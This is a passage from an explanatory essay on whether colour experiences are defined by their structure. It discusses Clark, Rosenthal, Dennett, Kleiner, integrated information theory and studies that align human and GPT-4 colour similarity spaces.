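Some philosophers reject this assumption. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, names Austen Clark and David Rosenthal as pioneers of using such spaces to study consciousness. In *Sensory Qualities* (1993), Clark arranges qualities according to which stimuli a person can tell apart, then defines each quality by its position, without mentioning the stimuli. Orange, for example, is defined as a hue between red and yellow, not as the way oranges look. Carnap had attempted something similar using only a list of which experiences are similar, but Clark can use measured degrees of difference.

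Rosenthal defines a mental quality by its role in telling stimuli apart. He thinks such qualities can occur without consciousness, and that a person becomes conscious of one by having a suitable thought about it. On his account, two people who make all the same discriminations have the same mental qualities, so an undetectable inversion of qualities is impossible.

Four villages could be 5, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7 kilometres apart, matching the distances between the colours in the lopsided space, but none of the villages would be an experience of red. Clark and Rosenthal therefore have to specify that the pattern holds among states with which somebody perceives things, whereas Carnap would have identified a quality with a place in the bare pattern. This is the same kind of answer that Russell gave Newman, and it brings in something besides structure.

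Even with this specification, one can ask why red looks more like orange than like blue. The natural answer is that this is because of what red, orange and blue each look like, just as Anna is older than Ben because of how old each of them is. If so, the similarities depend on the qualities and cannot be used to define them. A defender of the relational view can reply that not all relations work this way. Two villages are five kilometres apart, but not because of what either is like in itself. It is hard to decide whether colours are more like ages or locations. Someone who sees nothing but an even blue sky seems to experience a definite colour without comparing it with anything, which suggests that colours are more like ages. But she could still compare it, and Clark and Rosenthal can say that this ability is enough.

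### Dennett's coffee tasters

Daniel Dennett went further and denied that experiences have any intrinsic, private qualities. In "Quining Qualia" (1988) he imagined two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying the coffee they have tasted for years. Chase says the coffee tastes the same but he no longer likes the taste. Sanborn says he would still like the old taste, but his tongue or nose must have changed and the coffee now tastes different.

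Dennett asked how either of them could know. Chase's experience might have changed gradually, along with his memory of it, and Sanborn's standards might have changed without his noticing. Tests of how well they identify different coffees could provide some evidence, but they would measure what the two men can do. If the taste were an intrinsic quality that each man knew directly, neither should need such evidence. Dennett concluded that there are no qualities of the kind philosophers had described, only complicated dispositions to react, compare and remember.

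The story is a strong objection to the idea that people cannot be wrong about their own experience, at least when they compare their experience today with last year's. It is a weaker objection to intrinsic qualities, because a quality can be real even if people misremember it. Dennett would answer that there is no reason to posit a quality if it makes no difference that anyone could detect, even the person who has it. Chalmers would say that he believes in the taste of coffee because he experiences it whenever he drinks some, not because he needs it to explain anything.

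Dennett's example of a guitar string bears more directly on whether qualities have a structure. The sound of a plucked string may seem too simple to describe, but a listener who hears its overtones one at a time can then pick them out when the full note sounds again. A quality can therefore seem simple and still have parts, so the apparent simplicity of red is poor evidence that red has no parts.

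### Telling a real structure from an imposed one

A map of colours could be just a convenient way to record ratings. In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) ask what would make it a structure of experience itself. They say researchers usually require only that the points on the map stand for qualities and that the relations satisfy certain axioms, for example, that the distance from red to blue equals the distance from blue to red.

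This requirement is too weak. If one set of distances satisfies it, so does the same set multiplied by any positive number. Incompatible structures can also satisfy it. A topology on a collection of points is "discrete" if every subset counts as open, and "not discrete" otherwise. Any collection of at least two points can have either kind of topology, so by the usual requirement colour experience is both discrete and not discrete. Kleiner and Ludwig consider it a warning sign that anyone can prove this without knowing anything about experience.

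In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner connects the weakness with Newman's objection. By the usual standard, a claim about the structure of colour experience conveys only how many colours there are. This affects both those who think we can know only the structure of experience and those who think experience is nothing but structure.

As a remedy, Kleiner and Ludwig compare one experience with another and ask what changes. Suppose a person sees red, orange and blue, and red looks more like orange than like blue. If we replace the orange with pink, red may still look more like the second colour than like blue, so this feature of the experience remains. If we replace the orange with green, the feature may disappear. A structure belongs to experience if some feature of experience changes exactly when the structure is not preserved. An arbitrary list of pairs normally fails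 this test, because no feature of experience changes along with it.

Kleiner thinks that Newman's problem does not arise for a structure defined in this way. He presents this as a challenge to Chalmers's claim that such a construction always needs something beyond logic at its base. The definition does exclude trivial structures, but it relies on features of experience, such as how alike two colours look, and one can't explain what these are in purely logical terms. It therefore seems to confirm Chalmers's claim. It also leaves open whether the colours have a nature of their own, because a structure can be a real feature of experience without being all there is to it.

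### The same structure in the brain

Holger Lyre, Sascha Fink and Lukas Kob defend neurophenomenal structuralism, the view that experiences are wholly relational and that the brain has a structure that matches them. Lyre, who set out a programme for it in 2022, proposes a mapping from neural maps to similarity spaces. The mapping is a homomorphism, which preserves relations but, unlike an isomorphism, can match several neural states with a single shade of blue. To avoid Newman's objection, Lyre follows Russell in relying on spatial and temporal relations, which he thinks the sense organs pass on to the brain.

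On this view, neuroscientists can look for the parts of the brain that determine the content of an experience by measuring a similarity space and then searching for neural activity with the same arrangement. There is some evidence that different brains respond to colours in similar ways. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded the brain activity of 15 people who looked at reds, greens and yellows, and could then predict which colour a person was seeing from that person's brain activity. Bartels added that these findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

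Researchers must also decide which neural structure to compare with experience. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) argues that we can measure the structure of experience only through behaviour, including reports, and that the matching neural structure should therefore be able to affect behaviour systematically. It concludes that neither the brain's anatomy nor its causal structure is a likely candidate.

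In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) explain that integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a system such as the brain. Their most developed example is visual space. Any region we see includes smaller regions, lies within larger ones and overlaps its neighbours. They argue that neurons connected in a grid, as in the early visual cortex, form groups whose causes and effects include and overlap one another in the same pattern. The theory implies that this pattern is what it is for space to look extended.

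Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, sum up the theory as "all quality is structure". They mean that red has an internal structure, not that it is a place among the colours. This internal structure makes red what it is and explains why it looks more like orange than like blue. In Pereboom's terms, redness would be relatively intrinsic, like the shape of a triangle. On this theory, there is no content beyond structure, but two people with identical similarity spaces could have different experiences if the internal structures of their colours differed.

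So far this is only a conjecture about colour. Nobody can break down the redness of red by introspection. Grasso and colleagues suppose that a small group of densely connected neurons produces a structure they call a "kernel" for each colour, but Hendren and colleagues describe the colour kernel as a placeholder for now. They hope similarity spaces will help them find the kernel.

Hendren and colleagues also say that internal structure lets them answer Newman. The answer works for the physical side, because a network of causes is more than a bare pattern. But Kleiner objects that the theory assigns a mathematical structure to a system without explaining which parts of that structure correspond to which features of experience. Grasso and his colleagues have begun to explain this for visual space, but not for colour.

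Grasso and colleagues predict that altering the causal structure should alter an experience even if the brain's activity and the person's behaviour remain comparable. If behaviour includes everything the person reports, no experiment could confirm this. Their more specific predictions avoid this problem. For example, they expect damage to part of the visual cortex to leave a blind area and also distort the space around it, and a patient could report the distortion.

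### Matching colours without their names

The usual way to compare two people's similarity spaces is to compare Anna's ratings for red and yellow with Ben's. This assumes that Anna's red corresponds to Ben's red, which is the point in question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removed the names and used a computer to find the best match from the distances alone.

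They recruited participants online. After exclusions, the study included 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had some form of red–green colour blindness. There were 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs if one counts each colour paired with itself. The experiment and analysis had five steps:

1. Participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. Each person with typical vision rated up to 162 pairs.
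2. The researchers drew two separate groups of 128 people at random and pooled the ratings within each group.
3. For each group, a program placed the 93 colours in a space so that the distances fitted the ratings as closely as possible.
4. Another program matched the points of one space with those of the other, without any information about which colours they stood for.
5. The researchers put the names back and counted how many colours had matched themselves.

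They repeated the procedure with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison.

The fourth step is a search for something close to an isomorphism. In a simplified version, let *D*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between two colours in the first space and *E* the distance in the second. The program looks for the matching *f* that makes this sum, taken over all pairs of colours, as small as possible:

Σ [*D*(*x*, *y*) − *E*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))]²

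If the sum is zero, *f* preserves every distance. Suppose Anna's ratings are those in the table's lopsided space and Ben's are those in the last column. If we match each colour with the colour of the same name, the sum is 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. If we match her red with his green and her green with his red, the sum is 0. The program would select the second matching and so detect the swap. The real method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, uses probabilities instead of a one-to-one matching, so one group's red can lie between two of the other group's colours.

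| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When the program matched colours between groups with the same kind of vision, its wrong choices were usually close neighbours of the right colour. Between groups with different kinds of vision, it did little better than chance. Pairing the colours by name, as an ordinary comparison does, would have made the two kinds of vision look more alike, since the distances for typical and atypical vision had a correlation of 0.66 in one pair of groups. The match probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space. Participants with typical and atypical vision also did slightly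 different versions of the task, with different rating scales, but this is unlikely to explain so large a failure.

Participants may have relied partly on what they had learned about colour words, but studies of children make it less likely that language explains the whole result. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes research by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, who gave a simpler similarity task to children aged 3 to 12 in Japan and 6 to 8 in China. Although children of these ages and countries use colour words differently, their colour structures were quite similar to those of Japanese adults, with differences for some pairs.

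### What a match can show

Because human colour space is lopsided, successful matches between groups are evidence against a widespread swap. If most people in one group experienced red where most people in the other experienced green, the program should have matched red with green. But the group result doesn't show whether Anna and Ben have the same experiences. Oizumi, one of the study's leaders, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that he and his colleagues can't draw conclusions about individual differences. They estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgements for a reliable match, and they plan to collect ratings for all the pairs of colours from individual participants.

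Pooling can hide differences between individuals. If half of all people had one kind of colour space and half had another, two random groups of 128 would contain similar mixtures and so match well. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, found some evidence for such a division. They used 58 colours and made a separate space for each participant. A participant's own space predicted that person's further judgements better than other people's spaces did. The spaces fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and the other more continuous.

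These differences are awkward for a strict relational theory. If the identity of blue depends on its distance from every other colour, then a person who sees red and green differently from Anna also has a different experience of blue. On this theory, perhaps no two people have exactly the same experience of any colour. Clark and Rosenthal could reply that experiences can be more or less alike, depending on how similar their places among the colours are. That seems reasonable, but it means that the question whether two people see the same red no longer has a simple yes or no answer.

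Allen describes the hypothesis behind the matching studies as the claim that experiences with the same overall structure are identical. Kawakita and colleagues make the weaker claim that a match is necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. The match is necessary only in the structure of experience, not in the similarity ratings themselves, since two people with the same experiences might judge similarity by different standards.

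Schlick would have been less cautious. In 1932 he would have said that if all of Anna's and Ben's reactions to colours matched, there was nothing further to ask. Chalmers would accept the same data but say they leave the inverted spectrum possible, at least in the form where all of Ben's qualities are unfamiliar to Anna.

Language models can match human colour judgements, but the match does not settle what anyone experiences. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 93 colours, written as six-character computer codes, and asked for similarity ratings (*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, 2023). Aligning its ratings with those of people with typical vision correctly matched 91.4 per cent of the colours, compared with 11.8 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. Simple colour geometry does not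 explain the match, because two standard mathematical models of colour reached only about 4 and 5 per cent. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, 2026) later compared sixteen neural networks with human judgements and found that CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, came closest to their fine detail.

Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-4 experiences colours, and Allen uses language models to argue that a matching structure is not enough for experience. Clark and Rosenthal can agree, because they define qualities by relations among perceptual states, and the numbers a model gives in response to codes need not come from such states. They have to answer the case of the four villages in the same way, by distinguishing perceptual states from other things with the same structure.
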